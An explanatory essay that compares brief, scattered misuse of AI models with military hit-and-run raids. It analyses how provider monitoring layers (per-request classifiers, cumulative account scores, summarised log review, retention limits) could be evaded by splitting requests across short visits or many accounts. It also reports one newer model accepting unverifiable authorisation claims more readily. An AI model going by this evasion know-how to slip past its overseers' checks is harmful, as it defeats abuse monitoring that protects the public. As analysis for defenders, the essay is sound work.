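# Do brief, scattered misuse campaigns against AI models escape detection? A comparison with hit-and-run raids

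## What is being compared, and what would count as escaping detection?

Companies that run AI models for the public forbid some uses, such as help with computer break-ins or biological weapons, and monitor their traffic for people who try. Someone might still get forbidden help by asking for a little at a time over many short visits, so that no single visit looks bad enough to raise an alarm. Weak armies have long used hit-and-run raids against strong ones in a similar way, leaving before the stronger side can gather its forces. How similar the two tactics are depends on what a monitor counts and what "escaping detection" means.

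### The vocabulary of monitoring

A deployed model is a trained AI model that someone has put into service. It usually runs on the computers of a company, the provider, and customers send it text over the internet. People who download a model and run it on their own machines have no provider to monitor their use. Each message to the model is a request, sent through an account, and one continuous period of use by one account is a visit.

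An account may belong not to one person but to a firm whose product passes on requests from thousands of its own customers. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a documentation page for such firms, recommends that they attach a stable code to each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole firm. If a firm does not do this, the provider knows much less about who is asking.

Abuse monitoring is everything a provider does to notice, investigate and stop forbidden use. No company could pay people to read all of its traffic, so programs called classifiers do the first pass, scoring requests or answers for signs of forbidden use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several classifier designs. These include an ordinary language model instructed to judge the text, a model trained specially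 to classify it, and a small "probe" that reads the main model's internal activity while it works.

When the score is high enough, the classifier flags the request. A flag indicates only suspicion. In June 2026, OpenAI told users who ran into its extra safety checks that the notice did not by itself mean the company had found a breach of its rules.

The alarm threshold is the amount of suspicion at which a monitor blocks a user or calls for review. Providers use more than one. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes a threshold for single requests. If the content exceeds the severity limit for a category of harm, the service refuses the request and returns an error. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a threshold for accumulated behaviour. The system scores a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the conduct looks intentional,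 as when someone repeatedly tries to get the model to break its rules. Another AI model usually then reviews the case, though sometimes an employee does. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed a "threshold of abusive behavior".

OpenAI also tracks repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5. An organisation that keeps making them gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. A person who breaks misuse into small pieces mainly risks crossing cumulative thresholds like this one, since each piece is mild enough to pass on its own.

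Setting every threshold very low would produce more false positives, which are innocent requests or accounts that a monitor marks anyway. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent ones that it marks. At a rate of one in a thousand, a provider that handled a hundred million innocent requests a day would wrongly mark a hundred thousand of them. False positives are especially hard to avoid in computer security, because a person testing her own company's network asks much the same things as an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an account of work on monitors for Google's models, calls it particularly difficult in that field to prevent harm without over-triggering. The Frontier Model Forum says the same trade-off applies to detection in general, since systems that catch more abuse also tend to refuse more harmless questions.

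So the provider deliberately allows mildly suspicious activity that falls below each alarm threshold. Someone who stays below the threshold is relying on that tolerance rather than on a bug. It is still unclear whether many weak signs of misuse would be meaningful evidence when combined, and whether the provider combines them.

### A name for the tactic

Split-and-retreat probing means spreading misuse over many short visits and ending each one before the provider reacts. The phrase is a descriptive label with no established use in military writing or computer security. A campaign is all the visits that serve one actor's purpose, whatever accounts they come from.

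The established military terms are "raid" and "hit-and-run". The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines a raid as an operation to seize an area temporarily, for purposes that include securing information and destroying a capability, "culminating with a planned withdrawal". Withdrawal is therefore no sign that the attack failed. Hit-and-run is a looser term for a series of short surprise attacks by a force that cannot sustain a long fight and hopes to wear its enemy down over time. Brief, scattered misuse campaigns against AI models share the planned exit of a raid and the repetition of hit-and-run attacks.

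The label includes "probing" because a visit can also teach the actor what gets past the monitor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that sophisticated and persistent actors "continuously test our safeguards".

AI researchers use some related terms. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) measures "decomposition attacks", which break a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, and is concerned with "stateful" defences, which judge a user's separate requests together. But a decomposition attack can take place in one long sitting, so the term covers splitting up a task but not retreating after a brief attack.

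### Four properties of a campaign

Calling a campaign "brief and low-intensity" can mean one or more of four things: the visits are short, the requests come slowly, each request raises little suspicion because an innocent person could easily have sent it, or the requests come from many accounts, so that each account does very little. These properties vary independently, and a monitor that is sensitive to one may barely detect another.

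Suppose a newspaper runs a monthly prize crossword with forty clues, an AI provider forbids its model to solve the current puzzle, and four readers cheat.

Ada pastes in the whole puzzle, takes the answers and leaves within a minute. Bert keeps one conversation open all Sunday and asks forty plain vocabulary questions, such as other words for a small boat, without mentioning a crossword. Each morning for twenty days, Chloe types in two clues word for word and logs off. Dev opens ten accounts and enters four clues in each, all within ten minutes.

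| Reader | Length of visit | Rate of requests | Suspicion per request | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Under a minute | A single request | Very high | 1 |
| Bert | All day | Moderate | Very low | 1 |
| Chloe | A few minutes | Two a day | Medium | 1 |
| Dev | A few minutes | Low on each account, high in total | Medium | 10 |

All four could count as low-intensity in some respect. A threshold on single requests stops Ada, whose visit is the shortest. It may not stop Chloe, because plenty of people ask about a clue or two from an old puzzle. To catch her, the provider needs a count that carries over from one morning to the next. If that count is kept separately for each account, it does little against Dev, who looks like ten people asking about four clues each. Bert is the hardest to judge, because only someone who read the whole conversation with the puzzle at hand would notice that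 it contained the solution, and a teacher writing a vocabulary list might produce something similar.

The properties also conflict with one another. If a task takes *N* requests, an actor who sends *r* requests a day from each of *k* accounts needs *N*/(*k* × *r*) days to finish. Chloe's forty clues take twenty days at her pace. A low rate on a single account therefore makes a campaign slow, and speeding it up requires a higher rate or more accounts, either of which the provider can count. Making each request less suspicious has a different drawback. Bert asks vague questions, so he gets vague answers and has to do more of the puzzle himself.

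There is experimental evidence that the length of a visit matters on its own. *Let Them Steal* (2026) tests a defence against people who copy a model by collecting its answers. In one experiment, the researchers split a fixed number of queries into more and more sessions and reset the detector's suspicion score to zero at the start of each. As the sessions got shorter, the detector took longer to act and the defence did less damage to the copy. The simulated attacker kept everything it had gathered in earlier sessions. The result applies to a detector that resets every session. A provider's monitor need not do so, and the researchers leave adding up evidence across sessions to future work.

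Providers draw some of the same distinctions. In June 2026 OpenAI listed two triggers for its additional checks on biological and cybersecurity requests: the content of the current request or response, and a high volume of recent requests that its systems had judged potentially risky. After the second trigger, the checks could run for a while on everything the account sent to certain models, whatever the subject. The first trigger would fit Ada's case and the second is closer to Chloe's, though OpenAI did not say how much volume counts as high. The shorter July 2026 version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, omits both triggers.

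### Four meanings of escape

"Escaping detection" is just as vague, because a provider can miss a campaign at several points, and the actor may not care about all of them.

In the weakest sense, a request escapes detection if the provider does not block it and the model answers. This happens constantly but proves little, because a provider that uses a cumulative threshold may answer a mildly suspicious request and still count it against the account. For customers with zero data retention, whose request content is not kept, OpenAI also returns errors on individual suspicious cybersecurity requests, probably because it has less to review afterwards.

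In a stronger sense, a request escapes detection only if nobody flags it later either. Providers that keep logs can search them again with better tools or a new suspicion, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that such retrospective analysis can find patterns that real-time detection missed. Chloe may get her two clues every morning without trouble and still show up in a search of the month's records.

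The provider may also flag some of the requests and never connect them. Linking means establishing that separate accounts or visits belong to one actor. Without it, Dev's provider sees a handful of trivial offences and doesn't know that somebody has solved the puzzle. It might ban three of his accounts and leave seven running. In *Threat Intelligence*, a description of how its investigators work, Anthropic separates detecting suspicious activity from investigating it and from attributing it, and promises attribution only "where the evidence allows". Linking requires less than attribution, because a provider can work out that ten accounts have one owner without learning the owner's name.

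Finally, the provider may flag the requests, link them and ban every account involved, but only after the actor has what it wanted. If the newspaper posts what Dev wanted on Friday and the provider bans his accounts on Monday, the monitoring worked, but too late to stop him from succeeding.

Such lateness has occurred in real cases. Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse describes a group of data thieves who obtained a stolen AI API key, the credential that lets software use a paying customer's access. One attacker used it for roughly three weeks against further organisations. In another of the group's break-ins, at an enterprise software company, only hours passed between first access and bulk theft of data. Anthropic disrupted the activity, but only after the thieves had the data. These operations were far from faint, with AI agents doing much of the work at speed, so they are evidence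 about lateness but not about whether quiet misuse goes unseen.

This last meaning is the closest to the military one. The victims of a raid generally know they have been raided, and the raiders escape the response. A person who asks a model small questions may hope, more ambitiously, that the provider never notices.

The answer may therefore depend on what "escaping detection" means, and each meaning requires different evidence. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a monitor blocks or flags a given set of requests. Evidence of whether, and how soon, a provider links scattered accounts has to come mostly from the provider's own reports of its investigations. Those reports cannot include misuse that nobody flagged, however common it is.

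## Why do hit-and-run raids work, and when do they fail?

Raiders can get away even when their attack is detected, if the garrison cannot reach them in time. Military writers have long studied how a weak force can keep this head start and what happens when the force loses it.

### Leaving before help arrives

A raid ends with a withdrawal that the raiders plan before they attack. *Small Force—Big Impact* (Grimes, 1972), a US Army War College monograph on the raids of the Second World War, describes the usual sequence as secret movement to the target, a short and violent fight, a quick break in contact and a deceptive withdrawal. Raiders should not try to hold what they have taken, because that gives the stronger side time to arrive.

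Grimes distinguishes a raid from an ambush by what each side chooses. The target of a raid stays in one place, so the defender has in effect chosen the location and the raider chooses the time. The target of an ambush is usually moving, and the ambusher picks a spot and waits. Choosing the time is a large advantage because the raider can wait until the nearest strong force is far away or asleep.

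In the late 1920s, Mao Zedong's communist forces were much weaker than the Chinese government's armies. His rule for hit-and-run fighting was to retreat when the enemy advanced, harass them when they camped, attack when they tired and pursue when they retreated. He set it out in January 1930 in "A Single Spark Can Start a Prairie Fire", which is included in his *Selected Military Writings* (1963). A stronger enemy that chases such troops can exhaust itself without ever getting the battle it wants.

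The timing can be written as a condition that a raid has to meet:

time on target + time to withdraw < time to detect + time to decide + time to arrive

The left side is the raiders' time and the right side is the defender's. Both normally start when the attack begins. If a sentry spots the raiders on their way in, the defender's time starts earlier, and the raiders may have lost before they fire a shot. "Withdraw" here means reaching a place where the defender can no longer catch or find the raiders, which may be far from the target.

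Mobile artillery works under the same condition. Firing gives away a gun's position, because radar can trace a shell back to where it came from. The other side's gunners then have to work out the location, get permission to shoot, and wait for their own shells to land. If a crew needs two minutes to fire its rounds and one minute to drive clear, and the reply lands four minutes after the first shot, the crew escapes with a minute to spare. If the other side cuts ninety seconds from its calculations, the shells land after two and a half minutes, while the crew is still driving away.

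British commandos easily met the condition in March 1941, when they landed on the Lofoten Islands off northern Norway. According to Grimes, the nearest large German garrison was 50 miles away at Bodø, no German warships were known to be in the area, and there was no fighter airfield within 300 miles. Even if a ship had left Bodø at once, it would have needed five hours to arrive at ten miles an hour. Before leaving, the commandos destroyed 18 factories, sank 11 ships, took 216 German prisoners and burned nearly 800,000 gallons of fuel.

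Raiders can get away without achieving much, though. The commandos' first raids, on the French coast and Guernsey in the summer of 1940, did almost no damage. The men who crossed to France had been a unit for less than three weeks and went looking for any target they could find. By the time of the Lofoten raid, the commandos had trained for months and had specific things to destroy.

Turkish horse archers stayed too long at Dorylaeum, in what is now Turkey, in 1097. As Sean Edwards recounts in his RAND dissertation *Swarming and the Future of Warfare* (2004), they surrounded the leading part of a crusader army and began wearing it down with arrows. Several hours later, a second body of knights, which had been about five kilometres behind, rode into the back of the Turkish ring and routed it. The archers were faster than the crusaders and could have left at any point, but they had not noticed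 the second force.

A small party must still win the fight at the target, where it may be outnumbered. William McRaven, a US Navy officer, studied how small forces do this in a 1993 thesis and later a book. He compared eight operations, from the German glider assault on the Belgian fort of Eben Emael in 1940 to the Israeli rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976. His answer is "relative superiority", which Small Wars Journal summarises as the moment when a weaker force gains and keeps the upper hand over a larger one. The advantage can be local and short, for example while most of the defenders are asleep or on the wrong side of a river.

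The defence research organisation CNA (2020) notes that McRaven's theory has attracted criticism and prompted other writers to develop their own theories. The theory is limited by its choice of cases, because eight famous operations may suggest what good raids have in common but give little evidence of how often raids fail.

### Making the defender guard everything

A single raid rarely does much harm to a large army. Raids work mainly because of what the defender does afterwards to prevent the next one.

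During the American Civil War, the Confederate officer John Mosby seldom took more than a few hundred men on a raid. Grimes reports that, by the Union's own account, more than 50,000 of its soldiers were at times hunting him or guarding against him. If Mosby had 300 men, that is over 160 soldiers for each raider, and most of those soldiers would never have seen him.

T. E. Lawrence, a British officer who served with the Arab forces that rose against the Ottoman Turks in 1916, developed a theory of hit-and-run raids after two failures, which he describes in *The Evolution of a Revolt* (1920). Arab tribesmen first made a surprise attack on the Turkish garrison at Medina, without success. Lawrence then advised that they could hold a belt of rugged hills on the road to Mecca, but the Turks broke through in twenty-four hours. He concluded that irregular troops were as bad at defending a line as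 they were at attacking one.

So in January 1917 the Arabs stopped trying to block the road. They marched 200 miles north to Wejh, on the Red Sea coast, where they could threaten the railway that supplied Medina. The Turks gave up their advance on Mecca and went back. They put half their force into trenches around Medina and spread the other half along the track.

Lawrence tried to calculate how many men the Turks would need to hold the whole country against raiders who might turn up anywhere. He took the area as perhaps 140,000 square miles and assumed a fortified post of at least twenty men for every four square miles. Those figures give 35,000 posts and 700,000 men, though Lawrence's own total was 600,000. The calculation is crude, since nobody needs to guard empty desert as closely as a railway bridge. But it shows that a defender needs more men as the area he protects grows, while raiders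 need only enough for the place they have decided to hit.

Lawrence thought the Arabs could match the Turks with a fifth of their numbers if they were five times as mobile. He preferred blowing up an empty stretch of rail to attacking a defended station, and he said that many Turkish soldiers on his front never had a chance to fire at an Arab during the war. He called this approach a "war of detachment", as opposed to a war of contact, and Aboul-Enein and Aboul-Enein open an essay on guerrilla warfare with the term.

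Lawrence even took care not to do too much damage. If the railway had stopped working completely, the Turks might have abandoned Medina and concentrated their army somewhere more useful. He wanted them to stay where they were, short of food and harmless, so he broke the line only often enough to harass them.

Lawrence was judging his own campaign, and he had help that most raiders lack. The British navy supplied the Arab force with food and water on its march up the coast and supported it with guns, while the main Turkish army was busy facing the British in Sinai and Palestine. The raids also depended on a population that would not give the raiders away and on information, on which Lawrence says he spent more effort than any other staff he saw. The results were still large. By his count, the Arabs had taken 35,000 prisoners by the armistice, killed, wounded or worn out about as many, and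 captured 100,000 square miles with little loss to themselves.

### A model of attackers who cannot be seen

Lawrence's remark that a soldier is helpless without a target can be put into equations. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for a battle in which two forces wear each other down at rates that depend on their numbers. S. J. Deitchman adapted them in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) to find out how many regular soldiers it takes to beat guerrillas.

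Let *x* be the number of guerrillas still fighting and *y* the number of regulars. The regulars are out in the open, so each guerrilla can aim, and hits them at a steady rate *b*:

d*y*/d*t* = −*bx*

The guerrillas are hidden. The regulars can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are, and how often they hit anyone depends on how many guerrillas are in it. Their hits therefore depend on both numbers, with a constant *a* for the effect of this blind fire:

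d*x*/d*t* = −*axy*

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves d*x*/d*y* = (*a*/*b*)*y*. Integrating from the starting numbers *x*₀ and *y*₀ gives

*x*₀ − *x* = (*a*/2*b*)(*y*₀² − *y*²)

The two sides are evenly matched if they would wipe each other out, so that *x* and *y* reach zero together. That happens when

*x*₀ = *ay*₀²/(2*b*)

The guerrillas win if they outnumber this break-even number. Suppose there are 500 regulars, with *a* = 0.0001 and *b* = 0.1 per hour, values made up for easy arithmetic. The break-even number is then 0.0001 × 250,000 / 0.2 = 125. In this model, 126 hidden guerrillas beat a force about four times their size.

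The advantage comes from concealment. Suppose the same 125 guerrillas fight in the open, where the regulars can aim and hit at the same rate of 0.1. The regulars kill all of them and have √(500² − 125²), or about 484, men left. They lose about 16 soldiers instead of 500.

Concealment helps the guerrillas in two ways here. First, each regular starts the fight hitting 0.0001 × 125 = 0.0125 guerrillas an hour, an eighth of the rate at which each guerrilla hits regulars. Second, that rate drops as guerrillas fall, because the survivors are more spread out and harder to hit. If it stayed at 0.0125 throughout, the guerrillas would need about 177 men to break even instead of 125.

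Because of the square in the formula, the size of the group under attack matters a lot. With the same values of *a* and *b*, the break-even numbers are as follows.

| Regulars in one place | Guerrillas needed to break even | Regulars per guerrilla |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 250 | 31 | 8 |
| 500 | 125 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

Suppose the commander splits the 500 regulars into five posts of 100, too far apart to help one another. A band that attacks one post at a time loses five men at each, so 26 guerrillas are enough to destroy all five. Lawrence was trying to get the Turks to spread out their troops in roughly this way. The guerrillas lose their advantage once 2,000 regulars are in one place, but then the rest of the country has no garrison.

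Deitchman concluded that defenders could win by choosing the right weapons, countertactics and group sizes for each engagement. He was less hopeful that they could win with fewer troops. Defenders had greatly outnumbered the guerrillas in the recent wars they had won, and *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* calls those overall force ratios "extremely difficult to reduce".

Partial information, such as from a few informers or a mediocre sensor, can remove a good part of the regulars' disadvantage. In an extended version of the model, the regulars can see some share of the guerrillas and fire blindly at the rest. Compared with regulars who see every guerrilla, those who see none need twice the hit rate at the start of the fight to break even. Those who see a tenth need a hit rate about 65% higher, and those who see half need one only about 23% higher.

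The model leaves out most of the defining features of a raid. Neither side retreats or receives reinforcements, so the model doesn't include the timing condition. Both sides fight until one is gone, which raiders try to avoid. The model also leaves out civilians. Blind fire into an inhabited area kills residents, and some of their relatives may join the guerrillas, so *x* can increase when the regulars shoot more.

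Schaffer (1968) added supporting weapons and troop discipline or morale to such models, but still judged them inadequate for predicting how an insurgency would end, though useful for checking whether casualty claims were believable. Deitchman's equations cannot forecast a war and are best read as an explanation of why being hard to see is worth so many extra men.

### What separated winners from losers

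Edwards's RAND study provides some historical evidence on which advantages matter most. It examines 23 battles and campaigns between 329 BC and 2003 in which one side used swarming, or converging on an enemy from several directions. Swarming is similar to hit-and-run raiding, but swarming units usually strike, scatter and return repeatedly, while guerrillas tend to raid with one or two units and then end the fight.

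The swarming side won 14 of the 23 cases. Edwards recorded whether the swarming side was elusive (faster than the enemy or better hidden), whether it knew more than the enemy about where both sides were, and whether it could do damage from out of the enemy's reach.

| Advantage | Won with it | Won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge of both sides' positions | 13 of 16 | 1 of 7 |
| Elusiveness | 12 of 17 | 2 of 6 |
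| Ability to strike from out of reach | 5 of 7 | 9 of 16 |

All five forces that had all three advantages won. The difference in win rate between forces with and without an advantage was largest for knowledge. If the 14 wins had fallen at random among the 23 cases, a difference at least that large in favour of knowledge would occur about once in 200 tries. For elusiveness, the chance is about one in eight, which is weak evidence on its own. Forces that relied on tactical surprise won 7 of 11, about the same rate as the rest, so surprise mattered less than its reputation suggests.

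Edwards already knew who had won when he decided which advantages each force had. He also left out lopsided battles and, where the same kinds of opponents met twice, tried to include a win for each, so the 14 wins don't show how often such tactics succeed in general.

Edwards's results also depend on what he counts as winning. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali militia fought American commandos through the streets for most of a day. He puts the losses at 500 Somalis killed and 900 wounded, against 91 Americans killed or wounded. He counts the battle as a Somali win because the United States soon agreed to a ceasefire and withdrawal, but judged by casualties it would be an American win.

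The Chechen capital, Grozny, is the best example of elusiveness and knowledge not always being enough. In August 1996, about 3,000 Chechen fighters beat 12,000 Russian troops there. In the winter of 1999–2000, about 2,000 fighters faced 95,000 Russians and lost. Edwards credits the Chechens with both advantages in both battles, but in the second the Russians brought far more men and attacked from a distance with artillery and aircraft, while civilians were still living in the city.

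### How defenders have stopped raiders, and at what cost

Defenders have sometimes won by finding the raiders sooner. German submarines hunted Atlantic convoys in groups and did well until about 1942, when Allied aircraft began to carry radar. Submarines on the surface could no longer count on going unseen, and diving slowed them so much that they struggled to hide and keep up with a convoy at the same time. Edwards counts the campaign as a win for the submarines before this change and a loss after it.

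Other commanders have stopped raiders by cutting off their escape. In 329 BC Alexander the Great used part of his army as bait for Scythian horse archers in Central Asia. The archers gathered around it, and Alexander's other troops caught them before they could ride off. About a thousand archers died. Commanders have also trapped fast riders against rivers or the sea, or in mountain passes.

A target can also be strong enough to outlast the attack. In 1191 Richard I of England marched a crusader army down the coast of Palestine in a tight box, with infantry and crossbowmen on the outside. Turkish archers shot at it on and off for three weeks without breaking it up, and then lost the battle of Arsuf. Four years earlier, a crusader army in a similar formation had run out of water at Hattin and been destroyed. Edwards points out that this formation protects an army on the move but does not let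 it catch its attackers.

The British used several of these methods at once in the Second Boer War of 1899–1902. After losing their main towns, the Boers fought on as mounted raiders over a huge area. By the end of the war, the British had built about 8,000 small iron forts, called blockhouses, in lines joined by barbed wire. Garrisons could report riders at once by telegraph or telephone, and the wire slowed the riders down. Columns of cavalry swept the country to drive the Boers against these lines. In terms of the timing condition, the British needed less time to detect raiders and reach them, and the Boers needed more time to withdraw.

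British troops also systematically destroyed Boer farms and moved the women and children into camps, where they could no longer feed or shelter the raiders. Disease and hunger killed about 28,000 Boers in the camps, most of them children. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps, and the records missed many other deaths. The British cleared the farms while they were building the blockhouse lines, so it is hard to know how well the lines would have worked without the camps.

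In Malaya, where communist guerrillas fought the British colonial authorities from 1948 to 1960, the government focused on what the guerrillas did between attacks. It registered the population and issued identity cards, which made it harder for a fighter to pass as a villager. It moved roughly half a million rural people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded settlements, often by force. It also rationed food and searched people at the gates to stop them from carrying rice to the guerrillas in the jungle. Even if soldiers reached ambushes no faster than before, these measures made it difficult for the guerrillas to get food. They also put a large number of people who had attacked nobody behind wire and under curfew.

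Rhodesia's white-minority government relied more on speed. In the 1970s its army kept helicopters and small groups of soldiers ready to fly to any reported sighting of guerrillas and surround them before they could scatter. The army won most of these fights. The government also moved hundreds of thousands of Black villagers into guarded settlements, as the British had done in Malaya. But new guerrillas kept coming across the borders, and in 1980 the country became independent Zimbabwe under a government led by leaders of the guerrilla movement.

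## How does a provider notice misuse, and how long does each step take?

Soldiers must travel to reach a raiding party, but an AI provider can block an answer or close an account as soon as it decides to, because every request runs on computers that it or one of its cloud partners controls. Nearly all of its reaction time therefore goes into detecting misuse and deciding what to do about it.

How quickly a provider notices misuse depends on how much evidence each layer of monitoring needs. Some layers can block a single request before the user receives anything, so stopping early doesn't help the user evade them. Other layers need evidence from a whole conversation, several weeks of activity or a group of accounts, and short periods of use can slow them down.

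| Layer | What it examines | What triggers action | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The request and the conversation so far | The model judges the request to be forbidden | In the reply itself |
| Live classifiers | Requests and answers as they pass | A high score for one kind of misuse | During the exchange |
| Automated review | Stored requests, often in summary | A pattern across many requests | After the exchange; no published time |
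| Account scoring | Warning signs from all of an account's use | Enough accumulated risk | No published time |
| Human investigation | The account and outside information | A lead from a tool, a colleague, a partner or a public source | No published time |
| Warning or ban | The account's record | Repeated or severe violations | Usually seven days after OpenAI's warning to an organisation using GPT-5; otherwise no published time |
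| Changes for all users | Methods seen in earlier cases | A weakness that others could use | No published time |

Suppose that Chloe, who types in two clues from the forbidden crossword each morning and logs off, has just sent today's pair.

### While the model is answering

Chloe first has to get past the model. Developers train models to decline forbidden requests, and a refusal takes no longer than any other reply. The model judges each request in the context of the conversation, which is sometimes the only way to see what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. If Chloe opens a new conversation each morning and nothing carries over, the model sees only someone with two clues to solve.

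A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get a model to break its rules, can also succeed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so these figures don't show how often forbidden requests succeed in normal use. In another test, OpenAI let attacking models adjust their approach after each answer, and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, though the test becomes much harder as the number of attempts grows. A real attacker can easily try again after a refusal, so it matters whether anything outside the model is counting the attempts.

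Newer models don't always refuse more firmly than older ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at once alongside the model, each built to detect a particular kind of violation during the conversation. They have to be fast and use little compute, because they process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When one flags a violation, Anthropic can steer the answer away from harm by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads along with the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops Claude from answering. With Fable 5, Anthropic can instead pass a biology request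 to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field and so less useful to someone planning harm.

Some requests are bad enough on their own to justify a block. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists two categories that the company blocks by default. One is work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. The other is high-risk "dual use" work, which both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a software flaw. Defenders can apply to have the dual-use block lifted. For Fable 5, SecurityBrief UK reports that there are two more groups, low-risk dual use and benign use, and that each of the four gets a different response. Someone who splits up a forbidden task tries to make each piece look like it belongs in one of the milder groups.

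Blocking on a single request also affects many innocent people. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in its early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback to a weaker model. Up to one session in twenty therefore did have a fallback, and it is unlikely that so many users were planning harm. A threshold low enough to be triggered by Chloe's two clues would interrupt many more sessions.

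### After the visitor has left

Suppose the model answers both clues. Chloe logs off within minutes, but her request may stay in the provider's records, where automated systems can compare it with other requests.

Such comparisons can reveal signs of misuse that don't show in a single conversation. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave this example at a briefing covered in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Either conversation could come from a student, but together they look more like preparation for breaking into the company's systems. OpenAI also has a safeguard called "safety context", which brings together warning signs from separate conversations. It tested Astra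 with this safeguard on conversations about self-harm and violence.

Reading every stored conversation in full would take too long, so Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation. A system first condenses each interaction into a short summary, then analyses the summaries together to find account-level problems. Anthropic uses this method to look for harmful cyber activity and to monitor "computer use", in which Claude operates a computer for the user.

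How well this works probably depends on what the summaries keep. Chloe's twenty visits might become twenty lines that each mention a pair of crossword clues, and the pattern would be hard to miss. But the forty plain vocabulary questions Bert asked in one sitting might become a single line about synonyms that leaves out all the useful evidence. Anthropic doesn't say how soon after a visit the summary is written.

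Account scoring combines many signs into one number. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe a risk score from 0 to 100 that they developed at Anthropic. They add three parts: how threatening the actor seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or possible effects are. Multiplying the parts would give an account that had used Claude to build working malware a score of zero until somebody found a victim, but investigators want to see such accounts early.

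Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of different attack techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The most dangerous accounts often used ordinary types and numbers of techniques, but stood out for how they organised the AI to carry out a whole operation. A monitor that mainly counts suspicious acts would therefore rank some of the worst accounts too low. The results cover only accounts that Anthropic caught, so they don't show what the accounts it missed were like.

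A slow layer's findings can change how the fast layers treat a user's next visit. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, it has Astra refuse a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests and gives its monitoring systems more context on the users. If a provider treated crosswords the same way, a review on Tuesday night could lead to a refusal on Wednesday morning, even though Chloe's new clues looked no worse than the old ones. Logging off would not prevent this, so she would need to come back through an account that the provider did not connect with the first.

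### Investigators, bans and repairs

Some cases go to human investigators. Anthropic's investigators get leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They also compare accounts with typical usage to find spikes in activity, and they monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. Chloe's two clues a day would never produce a spike, but an investigator might still find her if she boasted about her method on a puzzle forum.

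In describing this work, Anthropic doesn't say how long any step takes. In one case from its September 2026 report, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Only a live block could have prevented this, because even a one-day investigation would have finished too late.

Providers can also limit how long misuse lasts without noticing it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a scheme that gives approved security professionals access with fewer blocks. Organisations in its entry-level tier must confirm that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under such a rule, the stolen key that the data thieves used for about three weeks would have stopped working within a week. From December 15, 2026, the entry-level tier will no longer accept long-lived keys.

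The same page gives some of the few response times that Anthropic publishes, though they concern applications rather than abuse. The company aims to decide on entry-level applications within two days and next-tier applications within two weeks, but says next-tier reviews are currently taking longer because of high demand. Careful human review is slow even when the applicant wants to cooperate and has sent in the evidence.

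Once a provider decides an account is abusive, it can warn the user or ban the account. Anthropic terminates accounts only in severe cases.

Providers also use what they learn to change the safeguards for all users. The quickest change is probably to the system prompt of a model already in service, since that is only text. Anthropic can also adjust the training of its models, which takes longer to reach users. Guru and colleagues report that after studying the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers and expanded its probes to detect the behaviour of the highest-risk actors. OpenAI has a rapid-response programme that works around the clock on newly found jailbreaks. It also retests old ones to check that its fixes still hold.

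These repairs can affect people the provider never noticed. If Dev's ten accounts lead a provider to recognise the current crossword, Chloe's next two clues may fail as well, even though nobody has examined her account. Neither company says how long it usually takes to fix a weakness after discovering it.

### How long the evidence lasts

The slower layers, in which systems summarise requests and investigators reread them, work only on requests the provider has not yet deleted. The retention period, which is how long the provider keeps requests and answers, therefore sets a deadline for the first review.

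OpenAI's API lets other companies' software send requests to its models. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from the user's history immediately and from its back-end storage within 30 days. But if a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to organisations' accounts.

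One flagged morning could therefore stay on Chloe's record for years and be compared with anything she does later. Logs of unflagged mornings might be deleted within weeks. A 30-day log would contain all of her twenty-day campaign, but only part of a campaign that lasted several months.

Anthropic may keep some chats for up to five years to train its models, if users allow it. It removes identifying details from these copies, so they probably don't help much in tracing a series of visits back to one account.

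### What zero data retention removes

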